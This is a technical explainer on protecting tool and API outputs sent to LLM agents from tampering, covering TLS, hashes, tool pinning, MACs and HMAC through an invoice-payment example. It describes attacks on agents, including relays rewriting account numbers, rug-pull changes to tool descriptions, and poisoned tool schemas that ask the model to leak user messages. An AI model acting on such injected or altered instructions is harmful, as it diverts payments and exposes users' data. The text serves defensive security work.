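# Authenticating tool and API outputs to LLM agents against tampering

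## How data reaches an agent and who can alter it

Authenticating a tool output means checking where the data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, before software acts on it. Banks and web browsers have done this kind of checking for decades. It has become a pressing problem for agents built on large language models (LLMs) because they act on outside data, often before any person has seen it.

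An agent consists of a language model and a host program. The model only turns text into more text, and the host program, which is ordinary software, does everything else, including carrying out the actions the model chooses. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The host program calls the model with a list of tools, executes the tool calls that the model returns, and feeds the results into the next round. A tool is a function that the host program can call when the model selects it, such as a database query or a bank transfer. Many tools do little more than call an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.

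The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools. Programs called servers offer the tools. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host that runs one client for each server. The clients carry the messages, while the host enforces security policy and manages the exchange with the model. Below, "host program" refers to the host and its clients together.

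### One call from start to finish

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and an employee tells it to pay invoice INV-1042. The host program sends the model this instruction along with a description of each tool. The model outputs a tool call: the tool's name, `get_invoice`, and the argument `INV-1042`. Since the model has no connection to the tool server, the host program turns that output into a message and sends it:

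```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-1042" }
  }
}
```

The server looks the invoice up in the company's records and answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"invoice\":\"INV-1042\",\"payee\":\"Northfield Paper\",\"account\":\"ACCT-1111\",\"amount\":4800.00}"
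    }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "invoice": "INV-1042",
      "payee": "Northfield Paper",
      "account": "ACCT-1111",
      "amount": 4800.00
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The layout follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omits some metadata that every real request carries. Both messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which the reply repeats the request's `id` so that the client can match the two. Over a network, under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each request as its own web request, and the server replies with either a single JSON object or a stream that ends with one.

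The account number appears twice in the tool's answer because a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as text for older clients. The host program may read one copy while the model reads the other, so an attacker who changes only one can still do damage.

The host program adds the result to the text it sends the model. The model then outputs a call to a payment tool with ACCT-1111 as the destination, and the host program executes it. The agent has no other record of Northfield Paper's account number, so an attacker who can change ACCT-1111 to ACCT-9999 at any point before the payment receives 4,800 euros.

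### Where an attacker can stand

There are four places to do it from.

A network attacker controls equipment that carries the traffic, such as a Wi-Fi access point or a router at an internet provider, but has no permission to read any of the data.

An authorised relay is an intermediary that the user has chosen to receive, read and forward traffic. A user might want one for a lower price, a single account for several model providers, central billing, or rules about which tools an agent may call. Relays are common in front of models. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, all interactive agents or front ends, and 23 of those accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address.

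Relays also sit in front of tool servers, where they are usually called gateways or reverse proxies. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing LLM API responses, gives a longer list of intermediaries, including middleware that inserts default settings or policy text, logging components, and third parties that the client trusts only partly or not at all. One request may pass through several of these. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that if the answer arrives wrong, the client may see that something happened but not which intermediary did it.

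A tool output goes from the tool server to the host program and then, because the model usually runs on a provider's machines, from the host program to the model. A relay in front of the model can therefore read every tool output, as Xie and colleagues note, even if it has no part in the connection to the tool server. The relay could change the account number before the model reads it, or leave the tool output alone and change the payment call that the model sends back.

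Most relays presumably do neither. Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened responses that 20 relays gave to harmless test requests, though four of the relays returned tool calls that the request had disabled. Relays also make benign changes, such as converting one API's format into another's or answering from a stored copy. Any check must tolerate these changes, because administrators will soon turn off a check that fails whenever a relay reorders two fields.

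An attacker who has compromised the tool server can write ACCT-9999 into the answer as the server composes it, so the message is already wrong when it is sent and does not change in transit.

An attacker in the last position needs no access to any message or server. The attacker changes the source that the server reads, for instance by persuading a clerk in the accounts department that Northfield Paper has moved to a new bank. The server then returns the false record exactly as it is stored. The same attacker can also add text to the record for the model to follow as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

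### What TLS protects on each connection

Nearly all remote API traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol indicated by the padlock in a web browser. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), dates from July 2026 and makes minor changes to the earlier text of version 1.3.

A connection begins with a handshake. Usually the server sends a certificate containing its name and public key, then signs the handshake with the matching private key, which shows that it is the machine the certificate describes. The two sides also derive shared secret keys, which they use to protect each record of the traffic that follows. If someone changes a byte, the receiver's check on that record fails. Rescorla designed the protocol to keep its security properties even when an attacker completely controls the network.

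That prevents most of what a network attacker could do. The attacker can still cut the connection, slow it down or observe roughly how much data crosses it, but cannot put ACCT-9999 into the answer.

The guarantee holds only between the two endpoints of a connection, though, and a relay is an endpoint, so a path with a relay has two connections. Suppose the tool server and the relay share the key k₁, and the relay and the host program share the key k₂. The server protects its answer with k₁. The relay must remove that protection to do its job, which gives it access to the plain JSON. It then protects what it forwards with k₂. If the relay alters the answer before forwarding it, the host program's check still succeeds because the relay used the correct key, so the check proves only that the bytes came from the relay.

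Luo and colleagues compare this with the classic man-in-the-middle attack, in which an outsider has to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the route. The relay doesn't need to do any of these. Users let it read the traffic but never agreed to let it rewrite what the agent executes, and the protocol doesn't separate the two permissions.

Recent changes to MCP do not alter this. Before the July 2026 revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a gateway had to end the TLS connection and parse the whole message to block a particular tool. The tool's name now also appears in an HTTP header, so the gateway can skip the parsing. But TLS also encrypts HTTP headers, so the gateway must still end the connection to read them, and it still has access to the decrypted body.

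Encrypting everything from the tool server to the host program would shut the relay out, but Luo and colleagues object that a relay needs to read some fields to route a request. Removing the relay is simpler where possible. With a direct TLS connection to the tool server, the host program can verify which server answered and that nobody on the network changed the answer. This protection stops where the connection ends, which for a large service is often a load balancer with more machines behind it. Where intermediaries have to stay, the evidence of origin must travel with the data across every connection, as a check value attached to the message, but the relay can change that value too.

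### The attacker a check must withstand

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes a network attacker that security researchers still use as a model. This "saboteur" can obtain, alter or replay any message that crosses the network. He is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone. Dolev and Yao assume that he cannot break the cryptographic functions and does not know other users' private keys.

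A saboteur who intercepts and alters messages can sometimes read a secret without breaking any encryption. Suppose E_B(M) is the message M encrypted so that only B can read it. A sends B the sender, content and receiver as the triple (A, E_B(M), B), and B acknowledges by returning the content encrypted for the sender, (B, E_A(M), A). The saboteur Z intercepts the first message and changes only the sender's name, so that B receives (Z, E_B(M), B). B then replies with (B, E_Z(M), Z), which Z can decrypt. The attack works because the sender's name is outside the encrypted part, and putting it inside repairs the protocol. Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version may look safer, but it makes the protocol breakable again.

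Dolev and Yao studied secrecy, which the invoice does not need, but their lesson still applies. An attacker can choose the contents of any field that the protection does not cover.

For tool outputs, the attacker can read, replace, delay, drop and repeat any message, including the check value sent with it, and lacks only the secret keys. The attacker may also be a customer of the same tool and collect genuine answers to their own questions. This worst case is a suitable assumption because a relay can do all of this in normal operation. A check value cannot prevent messages from being dropped. At most, it can ensure that a payment is missing rather than wrong.

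The network attacker and the relay both fit this description. A compromised tool server does not if it holds the key that makes the check values, because the attacker can then produce a valid check value for any account number. If the supplier's bank had authenticated the account details before the tool server received them, the server would be just another relay. The person who edits the source doesn't fit the description either, because they don't need to alter a message.

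### Five questions about one answer

When the JSON for INV-1042 arrives, there are five different things the company might want to know about it.

1. Is it unaltered? The account number that the host program received should be the one that the source sent.
2. Who produced it? A message can arrive with every byte intact and come from the attacker's own server.
3. Does it answer this request? The attacker can hold back the answer about INV-1042 and deliver a genuine answer about a different invoice, perhaps one of his own. The `id` in the JSON-RPC message does not help, since anyone on the path can read it and copy it. Comparing invoice numbers does help, provided the answer contains one and a check covers it.
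4. Is it recent? Northfield Paper may have closed an account last year that someone else now controls. A recorded answer from before the change is authentic, and it names the wrong account.
5. Is it true? If a clerk typed in a fraudster's account number, the answer can pass the other four tests and still send the money to the fraudster.

Cryptographers usually treat origin and integrity together. The lecture notes *Message Authentication* define the goal as letting a receiver detect almost any change made on the way, and also call this "data-origin authentication". The notes rank it above secrecy in one respect, because people may not mind who reads a message but will want to know who sent any message they act on. Checking whether an answer fits the request and is recent requires extra data inside the protected part of the message, and no check value can show whether the answer is true.

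### Who does the checking

The host program has to verify the check value, and the model should have no part in it. Verification is exact arithmetic on exact bytes, using a key, and ordinary software can do it in a few lines of code. A model receives text, and if that text contains "signature verified", the model can't reliably tell whether the host program or the attacker wrote it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) suits this arrangement because a tool's result reaches the client before it reaches the model. The MCP specification already recommends that clients validate results at this point. It also lets a tool publish a schema that describes the fields a result must contain, and clients should check structured results against it. This check catches only malformed results, so it would not detect that ACCT-1111 had been replaced with ACCT-9999, because both are strings.

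Under *AEX*, the verifier may be the client, a software library inside it, a gateway or an auditor, and it needs both the original request and the response. A company that verifies responses only at its gateway has to trust everything between the gateway and the host program, because an account number altered there would go unnoticed.

Data can still be altered between the host program and the model, even when the host program has verified everything it received. But the host program can keep its own copy of the verified account number and compare it with the destination in the model's payment call before any money moves.

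## Unkeyed hashes and the attacker who recomputes them

The simplest check value is one that anybody can compute from the data. The tool server computes it and sends it with the answer, and the host program recomputes it on arrival and compares the two values. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) calls this a checksum, meaning a value that depends on the contents of the data and accompanies them so that someone can detect changes.

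As a toy example, suppose the message m is an amount in euros and the checksum is m mod 97, the remainder after dividing m by 97. Since 1200 = 12 × 97 + 36, the sender transmits 1200 together with 36. If a faulty program changes 1200 to 1300, the receiver computes a remainder of 39 instead of 36 and rejects the message. This checksum catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits, because neither can change a number by a multiple of 97. International bank account numbers (IBANs) use the same division for their two check digits. A random replacement goes undetected about one time in 97.

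An attacker can fool the toy checksum with mental arithmetic by adding multiples of 97 to the amount. For example, 9154 also leaves a remainder of 36. A cryptographic hash function is a checksum for which finding another input with the same result is infeasible. It maps a message of any length to a fixed-length output, the digest, and changing one character produces a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The computation uses no secret, so everyone who hashes the same bytes gets the same digest.

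Cryptographers want three properties from such a function H:

| Property | What the attacker has | What the attacker must find | Tries for a 256-bit digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | a digest d | any message m with H(m) = d | about 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | a message m | a different message m′ with H(m′) = H(m) | about 2²⁵⁶ |
| Collision resistance | a free choice of messages | any two different messages with the same digest | about 2¹²⁸ |

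These figures are for generic attacks, which try messages until one works and can be used against any hash function. Each try matches a given digest with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, which explains the first two rows. Collisions take fewer tries because the attacker can compare the digests of every pair of messages. A collection of k messages contains about k²/2 pairs, so 2¹²⁸ messages give about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, and the expected number of matches is one half. All three attacks need far more tries than any computer can make.

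NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same strengths for SHA-256, except that second-preimage strength falls slightly as the message gets longer, to about 236 bits for a 64-megabyte message. For an 88-byte invoice record, the loss is less than half a bit. The preimage figure holds only if the message could be anything. An attacker who knows a whole record except for four digits of the account number can recover them from the digest in at most 10,000 tries.

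### Replacing the message and the digest together

Suppose the tool server sends the pair (m, H(m)), where m is the answer about INV-1042. A relay replaces m with its own answer m′, which has ACCT-9999 in place of ACCT-1111. Because H is public, the relay can also compute H(m′), and it forwards (m′, H(m′)). The host program hashes m′ and compares the result with the digest it received, which is also H(m′), so the check always passes.

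In the toy version, the attacker discards (1200, 36) and sends (9200, 82). The receiver divides 9200 by 97, gets a remainder of 82, and accepts.

This argument holds for any choice of H. If SHA-256 replaces division by 97, or SHA-512 replaces SHA-256, the attacker still only has to run the function once, as the honest server does.

SHA-256's collision resistance only stops an attacker who needs two messages to share a digest. The relay doesn't need this, because it can replace the original digest along with the message. Packt's *MAC versus CRC* makes this point about the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum designed to detect transmission errors. Finding two messages with the same CRC is easy, but an attacker doesn't need to, since he can compute the correct CRC for any message and replace both the original message and its CRC.

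MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attack patterns, lists this one as checksum spoofing and gives three conditions for it:

- The attacker can intercept a message, modify it and pass it on.
- The checksum travels where the attacker can intercept and modify it too.
- The attacker knows everything needed to compute the checksum.

A relay has to intercept messages to forward them, so a company that needs the relay can't stop it from intercepting them. The company can instead send the digest by a path the attacker doesn't control, or make the check value depend on a secret key.

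Encrypting the checksum can fail to prevent tampering, even by an attacker who can't read the message. Suppose the amount is 1200 and its checksum is 36, the remainder after dividing by 97. The sender hides the amount by adding a secret number r and hides the checksum by adding a secret number s, modulo 97. The attacker sees only 1200 + r and 36 + s. He adds 8000 to the first number and 46 to the second, because 8000 leaves a remainder of 46. The receiver subtracts r and s and gets 9200 and 82, which match. WEP, an early encryption standard for Wi-Fi, protected its messages with a CRC, and attackers exploited the same regularity. A cryptographic hash doesn't have this regularity. But if the encryption works by adding secret numbers, an attacker who already knows the message can compute the digests of the original and altered messages and add the difference to the encrypted digest.

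### What a digest in an HTTP message detects

*Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024), the web standard for sending digests, also known as RFC 9530, defines two HTTP headers. `Content-Digest` covers the body of the message as sent, and `Repr-Digest` covers the complete resource even when the message contains only part of it. The specification states that these fields are "not intended to be a general protection against malicious tampering". An attacker on the path can remove the digest or replace it with one computed over altered data.

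An attacker may find it easier to remove the digest than to recompute it. The standard lets a receiver ignore any digest and lets a server ignore a client's request for one. A host program that treats digests as optional will therefore not flag a response without one.

The fields do catch accidental changes, including some that TLS can't, such as damage from a bug while the data is in a relay's memory. Suppose a relay converts number formats and turns 4800.00 into 480.00, while both TLS connections work correctly. If the relay passes on the server's digest unchanged, the host program finds the mismatch and can refuse to pay. With SHA-256, the chance that random damage leaves the digest unchanged is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

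A digest covers exact bytes, and Polli and Pardue don't define a canonical form (one agreed way of writing the same JSON), so a relay that harmlessly reorders two fields will break the check. An honest relay could avoid the failure by computing a fresh digest, but a match would then show only that nothing has changed since the relay.

A SHA-256 digest in a header is safe against attackers only if TLS, a signature or some other mechanism stops them from replacing the digest. TLS won't stop a relay from doing so, because the relay sits at the end of a TLS connection. A developer could miss this because the standard marks SHA-256 and SHA-512 as "Active" and suitable for use against attackers, while it marks MD5, SHA-1, CRC32c and several older checksums as "Deprecated" and forbids their use where there may be an attacker.

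### A digest from a channel the attacker cannot alter

Unkeyed hashes work well when the digest arrives separately from the data. *Cryptographic Hashes*, in UC Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, gives the example of Alice, who has downloaded a copy of Ubuntu, possibly from a server she has no reason to trust. She hashes the file and compares the result with the digest that Ubuntu's developers have published. If she has the true digest d, an attacker must find a different file that also hashes to d. This is the second-preimage problem, and solving it takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries. If the attacker can also change the published digest, the textbook notes, he can replace it with the hash of his own file.

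Both cases use the same hash function and differ only in how the digest reaches the verifier. Manning's *Message authentication codes* explains that hash functions in general provide integrity or authentication thanks to an additional trusted channel. The channel can be slow and carry little data, because a SHA-256 digest is only 32 bytes. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) suggest using a business card, which is too small for a public key but has room for its digest. Anyone who has the card can later check a key that arrives over an untrusted network.

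A web page can serve as the second channel if the host program reaches it over a direct TLS connection to the publisher. If the program fetches the page through the same relay that delivers the data, it has only one channel. A relay also can't alter a digest that the host program has already stored, provided the attacker can't write to the host program's disk.

### Pinning tool descriptions

Pinning means storing a digest in advance and comparing later copies with it. Agents can use it to detect changes in tool definitions. Before a model can call a tool, it needs a definition from the MCP server: a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments. The model uses this definition to plan its actions. Typically, a user approves the tool once. *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting multi-step attacks on MCP agents, points out that a server can change the definition after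 this approval and that the client has no built-in way to detect the change.

An attacker who controls the invoice server could exploit this without changing any of its answers. On the day of approval, the description of `get_invoice` reads "Returns the payee, account and amount for an invoice". A week later, the attacker adds a sentence telling the model that Northfield Paper now uses ACCT-9999. This is called a rug pull. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes rug pulls to the protocol's lack of integrity checks on tool definitions and reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

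Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that fills this gap with what the company calls tool pinning. According to a blog guide to the scanner, *MCP-Scan* (2025), it stores a hash of every tool description on the first scan and warns the user if a later scan finds a change. The ordinary scanner runs only at installation or when someone starts it, so a server could show a false description after one scan and restore the true one before the next. The same guide recommends a separate proxy mode for watching live sessions. A host program could also detect such changes itself by checking the hashes each time it receives the list of tools, before the model reads it.

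The digest should cover more than the tool's description. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a blog post that proposes its own checking scheme, shows how an attacker can leave a weather tool's description unchanged but add an argument called `context`, using its schema to ask the model to include recent user messages. An attacker can also delete the label that marks a tool as read-only. The scheme therefore hashes seven fields, including the description, both schemas and labels like this one. It blocks all four altered tools in the post's demonstration, as expected, since any change to the hashed fields changes the digest.

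Collision resistance matters here, although it did not protect the invoice answer. The attacker may be the tool's publisher, who writes both versions of the description. He could look for a harmless text and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and swap them later. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ tries with SHA-256. MD5 is known to be vulnerable to collision attacks, so a scanner that pinned MD5 digests could miss the swap.

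A matching digest proves only that the definition is the one the user approved. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* acknowledges that a tool described as reading a file will pass every time even if it deletes the file. If the definition was already malicious on the first scan, the scanner stores the malicious version and compares later scans against it. The digest also doesn't cover the server's code, which *MCP-38* notes an attacker can replace without changing the tool's interface. A mismatch doesn't always mean an attack, since developers also revise descriptions for good reasons. A user who sees a warning after every update may well start approving changes without reading them.

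It is unclear how often rug pulls happen. PolicyLayer (2026), a vendor's security reference, found no publicly named victim in production as of April 2026, only working demonstrations and formal descriptions of the threat. This is weak evidence that the attack is rare, because victims might not notice it. Pinning requires only one hash per tool, so it seems worth doing anyway.

### Why pinning fails for the invoice answer

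A tool's definition should stay the same from one call to the next, but its outputs should vary. Suppose the host program pins the digest of the first `get_invoice` response. The next call, for INV-1043, returns a different invoice, so the digest differs. It would also differ if a relay had changed the account number, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the output was tampered with. The host program would have to either reject every other invoice or accept mismatches, which would make the pin useless.

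Obtaining the correct digest before each call makes sense only for large outputs. Computing H(m) requires m, so a trusted source that could hash the record for INV-1042 could just send the company the account number. With a file of several gigabytes, the host program might download the file through a cheap relay and fetch its 32-byte digest over a direct connection to the server. An invoice record is only 88 bytes long, so the company might as well fetch the record itself over the direct connection.

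The host program can still pin the part of the answer that should not change. Once someone has confirmed Northfield Paper's account by telephone, the program can store ACCT-1111 and hold any payment to that supplier that names another account. This doesn't require a hash. The method fails for a supplier the company has never paid. When Northfield Paper changes banks, the program also can't tell the genuine new account from an attacker's, so someone has to confirm it by telephone again.

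When the host program couldn't have known the data before the call, the check value usually has to travel along the same path as the answer. It can protect the answer there only if the attacker can't compute it, so computing it must require a secret key.

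## Message authentication codes and the shared secret key

A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value, or tag, computed from the message and a secret key. The tool server and the host program both hold the key. The server sends the tag with its answer, and the host program recomputes the tag and compares the two, as it would with a digest. A relay that changes ACCT-1111 to ACCT-9999 can't compute a matching tag without the key. TLS also relies on keys that two parties share, but when the answer passes through a relay, the relay is one of those parties.

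The key must reach both sides through a channel that the relay can neither read nor alter. For example, an administrator might copy the key from the tool provider's website over a direct connection when setting up the agent. One key can then protect millions of answers, whereas a digest has to be sent through a separate channel for every message.

### The forgery game

A MAC consists of three algorithms:

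- Key generation picks a key k at random.
- Tagging takes k and a message m and returns a tag.
- Verification takes k, m and a tag, and accepts or rejects. It must accept every tag that the tagging algorithm produces for m under k.

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game between an attacker and someone who holds the key.

1. The key holder generates k and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits any messages he likes and receives the correct tag for each. He can study the earlier tags before choosing the next message.
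3. The attacker outputs a message he has not submitted, together with a tag. He wins if verification accepts them.

A MAC is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An unkeyed hash fails because the attacker can skip step 2 and hash any message directly.

An attacker could have the ability that step 2 gives him in practice. Suppose the relay's operator also sells goods to the company. He can send it invoices with whatever text he likes, and when the agent looks them up, the server tags the records and sends them through his relay.

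The attacker also wins if his message is useless to him, such as a string of random bytes. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST publication, call this an existential forgery. In a universal forgery, the attacker can tag any message. To steal the invoice payment, he needs something in between, a valid tag on one particular record. Designers try to rule out even existential forgeries because they can't know in advance which messages some program will act on.

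Sending an old answer again with its original tag doesn't count as a forgery, so a secure MAC does not prevent replay by itself.

### A MAC that is safe for one message

Suppose the answer is just a number m from 0 to 100, giving the position of the supplier's account in a list. The key is a pair of secret numbers, a and b, which are also between 0 and 100, and the rule is

tag = (a·m + b) mod 101.

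With a = 17 and b = 42, the message 12 gives 17 × 12 + 42 = 246, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 101. The server sends 12 with the tag 44.

The relay wants the agent to pay account 20 instead. It knows that 12 has the tag 44, but for every possible a there is exactly one b that produces this tag. That leaves 101 possible keys, and each gives a different tag for message 20:

| If a is | b must be | and the tag of 20 is |
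|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 32 | 52 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 17 | 42 | 79 |
| 100 | 56 | 36 |

Each time a goes up by 1, the tag for message 20 goes up by 8, modulo 101. Because 101 is prime, 101 steps of 8 reach every number from 0 to 100 exactly once, so all 101 tags are equally likely and a guess succeeds with probability 1/101. The same is true for any message other than 12. A faster computer doesn't help the relay, because what it has seen fits all 101 keys equally well.

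This protection ends if the server uses the same key again. Suppose it later sends message 20 with its correct tag, 79. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

8a ≡ 79 − 44 = 35 (mod 101).

Since 8 × 38 = 304 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, multiplying both sides of 8a ≡ 35 by 38 gives a ≡ 35 × 38 = 1330 ≡ 17. Then b ≡ 44 − 17 × 12 ≡ 42. The relay now has the whole key and can compute a valid tag for any message, such as 8 for account 99.

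The server would need a new a and b for every answer. Some fast MACs, such as Poly1305, derive fresh secret numbers for each message from one long-term key. A MAC can also reuse its key safely if it mixes the key and the message with a cryptographic hash function.

### Why the key cannot simply go in front

The obvious way to compute a tag is to hash the key k followed by the message m, which gives H(k || m), where || means joining two strings end to end. But if H is SHA-256, an attacker who doesn't know k can still compute some valid tags.

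The toy checksum from before, the remainder after division by 97, shows how. Let the key be 5 and the amount 1200. The server joins them into 51200, divides by 97 and sends the remainder, 81, as the tag. The relay can add a zero to the amount without knowing the key, because long division carries only the remainder over to the next digit. It computes 81 × 10 + 0 = 810, divides by 97 to get a remainder of 34, and forwards 12000 with the tag 34. The receiver puts the 5 in front, divides 512000 by 97, also gets a remainder of 34, and accepts an amount ten times too large.

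SHA-256 also processes its input from left to right, mixing 64-byte blocks one by one into a 256-bit internal state. The final state is the digest, so anyone who has the digest can continue hashing from that point, which is called length extension.

A 32-byte key and the 88-byte invoice record make 120 bytes. SHA-256 pads this input to fill three blocks, and the padding includes the input's length. The tag is SHA-256's internal state after the third block. The attacker loads the tag into his own copy of SHA-256, feeds in some text X, and gets the correct tag for the record followed by the padding and X. He needs to know the key's length to write the padding correctly, but he can try several lengths.

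The attacker can only add to the end of the message, and the padding bytes remain in the middle. A JSON parser would probably reject the result. A format made of `name=value` pairs is more vulnerable, because the attacker can append `&account=ACCT-9999`, and some programs use the last value when a field appears twice.

Putting the key at the end, as H(m || k), stops this attack but makes the tag's security depend on the hash's collision resistance. If an attacker finds two messages of equal length with the same digest, they will usually have the same tag under every key. The attacker can search for such a pair without knowing the key, get the server to tag one message, and send the other with that tag. A tool's publisher could similarly swap descriptions pinned with MD5.

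### HMAC

Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specify a construction that uses the key twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) || H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) || m))

With SHA-256 as H, the computation runs as follows.

1. Add zero bytes to the key K until it is 64 bytes long, the size of one block. This gives K₀. If the key is longer than 64 bytes, hash it first.
2. Combine K₀ with ipad, the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which flips each bit of K₀ where ipad has a 1.
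3. Put the result in front of the message and hash them together. This is the inner digest.
4. Combine K₀ with opad, the byte 0x5C repeated 64 times, put the result in front of the inner digest, and hash again. The output is the tag.

The inner hash puts the key in front of the message, as the failed construction did. But the attacker can't extend it without knowing the inner digest, and he sees only the output of the outer hash. Extending the outer hash doesn't help either, because the verifier's outer hash always takes exactly one block of key material and one 32-byte digest, and an extended input would be longer.

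Developers can test their code against an example in GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*. For the key `It's a Secret to Everybody` and the message `Hello, World!`, HMAC-SHA256 gives a tag that begins with `757107ea` and ends with `8b043e17`.

The strongest attack on HMAC that Krawczyk and colleagues knew of relies on collisions among tagged messages. With a 128-bit hash such as MD5, it needs about 2⁶⁴ messages tagged under the same key. Sending that many over a link carrying a gigabit per second would take 250,000 years. The attacker can't speed this up with his own computers, as he could in an ordinary collision search, because the key holder has to compute every tag. For SHA-256, the number of messages rises to about 2¹²⁸. Sönmez Turan and Brandão also put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery at 128 bits. The supporting proof assumes that the function mixing each block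 into the state behaves like a random function to anyone without the key.

NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists HMAC, KMAC and CMAC as the three approved general-purpose MACs. In June 2025, NIST proposed withdrawing its 2008 HMAC standard and moving the specification to the publication that Sönmez Turan and Brandão had drafted. The draft keeps the HMAC formula but doesn't approve SHA-1 for use in it.

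### Guessing the tag or the key

An attacker can always guess a t-bit tag at random, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The probability that at least one of q guesses succeeds is therefore at most q/2ᵗ. If tags are 32 bits long and the verifier checks a thousand attempts per second, the attacker can make 86.4 million guesses in a day and has about a 2% chance of success. With 256-bit tags, the same number of guesses has a chance of about 2⁻²³⁰.

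Some applications shorten the tag to save space. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least half of the hash output and never less than 80 bits, which for SHA-256 means at least 128 bits. Sönmez Turan and Brandão permit tags as short as 32 bits, but require systems to retire the key after a set number of failed verifications. In their example, a system with 64-bit tags that tolerates a forgery probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ can allow 2²⁴ failures, or about 17 million. An invoice tool has no reason to shorten its tag, since the full tag takes only 32 bytes.

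The bound assumes that the verifier accepts only full-length tags. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-6331* describes a flaw in a verification function that checked only that the tag wasn't too long, so it could accept an empty one. An attacker can then choose t = 0 and be certain to succeed on the first guess. The fix requires the exact tag length.

A careless comparison can also reveal the tag. Many programs compare two strings byte by byte and stop at the first difference. *Webhook signature verification and security*, a guide on a personal website, explains that an attacker who measures how long a rejection takes can learn how many leading bytes of his forged tag are correct. He tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes slightly longer to fail, and moves on to the second. He can then find a 32-byte tag with at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 different guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶. He would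 have to repeat each guess many times, because network delays vary by far more than the time it takes to compare a byte. Preventing the attack takes almost no effort. GitHub tells developers never to use the plain `==` operator and to choose a constant-time comparison, which takes the same time wherever the strings differ.

If the key is weak, guessing the key is easier than guessing the tag. An attacker with one genuine answer and its tag can test candidate keys on their own computer, where no limit on failed verifications applies. A key of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possible values, about 209 billion, and a machine testing a billion per second would try them all in three and a half minutes. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a key of at least 128 bits, and it should come from a random number generator rather than a person.

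### A webhook from a payment company

A webhook is a message that a service sends to a customer's server when something happens, such as a successful payment. The server often acts on it without human oversight, much as an agent acts on a tool output. Stripe, a payment company, protects its webhooks using HMAC with SHA-256. Its documentation, like most webhook documentation, calls the tag a signature, but it is a MAC.

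Stripe generates a separate secret key for each address that receives webhooks, and the customer copies it from Stripe's website. For every message, Stripe joins the time of sending, a full stop and the JSON body, computes the tag over the whole string, and puts the time and the tag in an HTTP header. The receiving server does the same computation:

```python
signed = timestamp + b"." + raw_body
expected = hmac.new(key, signed, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
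if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, received_tag):
    raise ValueError("wrong tag")
```

The tag covers the timestamp, so nobody between the sender and the receiver can change it undetected. Stripe's libraries reject messages more than five minutes old by default.

The receiver must compute the message authentication code over the body exactly as it arrived. Stripe warns that verification fails if a web framework changes the raw body beforehand, and GitHub gives the same warning about proxies and load balancers. A relay that reorders two JSON fields would therefore cause verification to fail, as it would with an unkeyed digest. Because the relay can't compute a new code, either it must leave the bytes unchanged or the two ends must agree on a canonical form.

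A tool server could protect its answer about INV-1042 in the same way. The host program would verify the tag before parsing the JSON, and a relay that inserted ACCT-9999 would have to guess a valid 256-bit tag.

### Everyone who can verify can forge

A valid tag shows that someone with the key made it for exactly this message, but not which key holder did. The host program needs the key to verify tags, and it can use the same key to make them. This does no harm in an ordinary exchange, because the host program knows which tags it made and can attribute the rest to the tool server.

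An outsider can't conclude from a valid tag that the tool server wrote the answer. Suppose the company pays ACCT-9999, loses the money, and shows a court the tagged answer as proof that the server supplied the wrong account. The server's operator can reply that the company could have written and tagged the answer itself. The tag would be valid either way, so giving the court the key wouldn't settle the dispute. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that the assurance from a MAC is not transferable to third parties, unlike that from a digital signature. Some protocols use this property on purpose. Off-the-Record, a protocol for private chats, reveals its old MAC keys once the recipient has checked the messages, so that a published transcript can't prove who wrote it.

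For an agent, it matters more who else has the key. A company might give it to the gateway in front of its tool servers so that the gateway can check tool outputs for every agent. The gateway could then also change an output and compute a valid new tag, and the MAC would not reveal the change.

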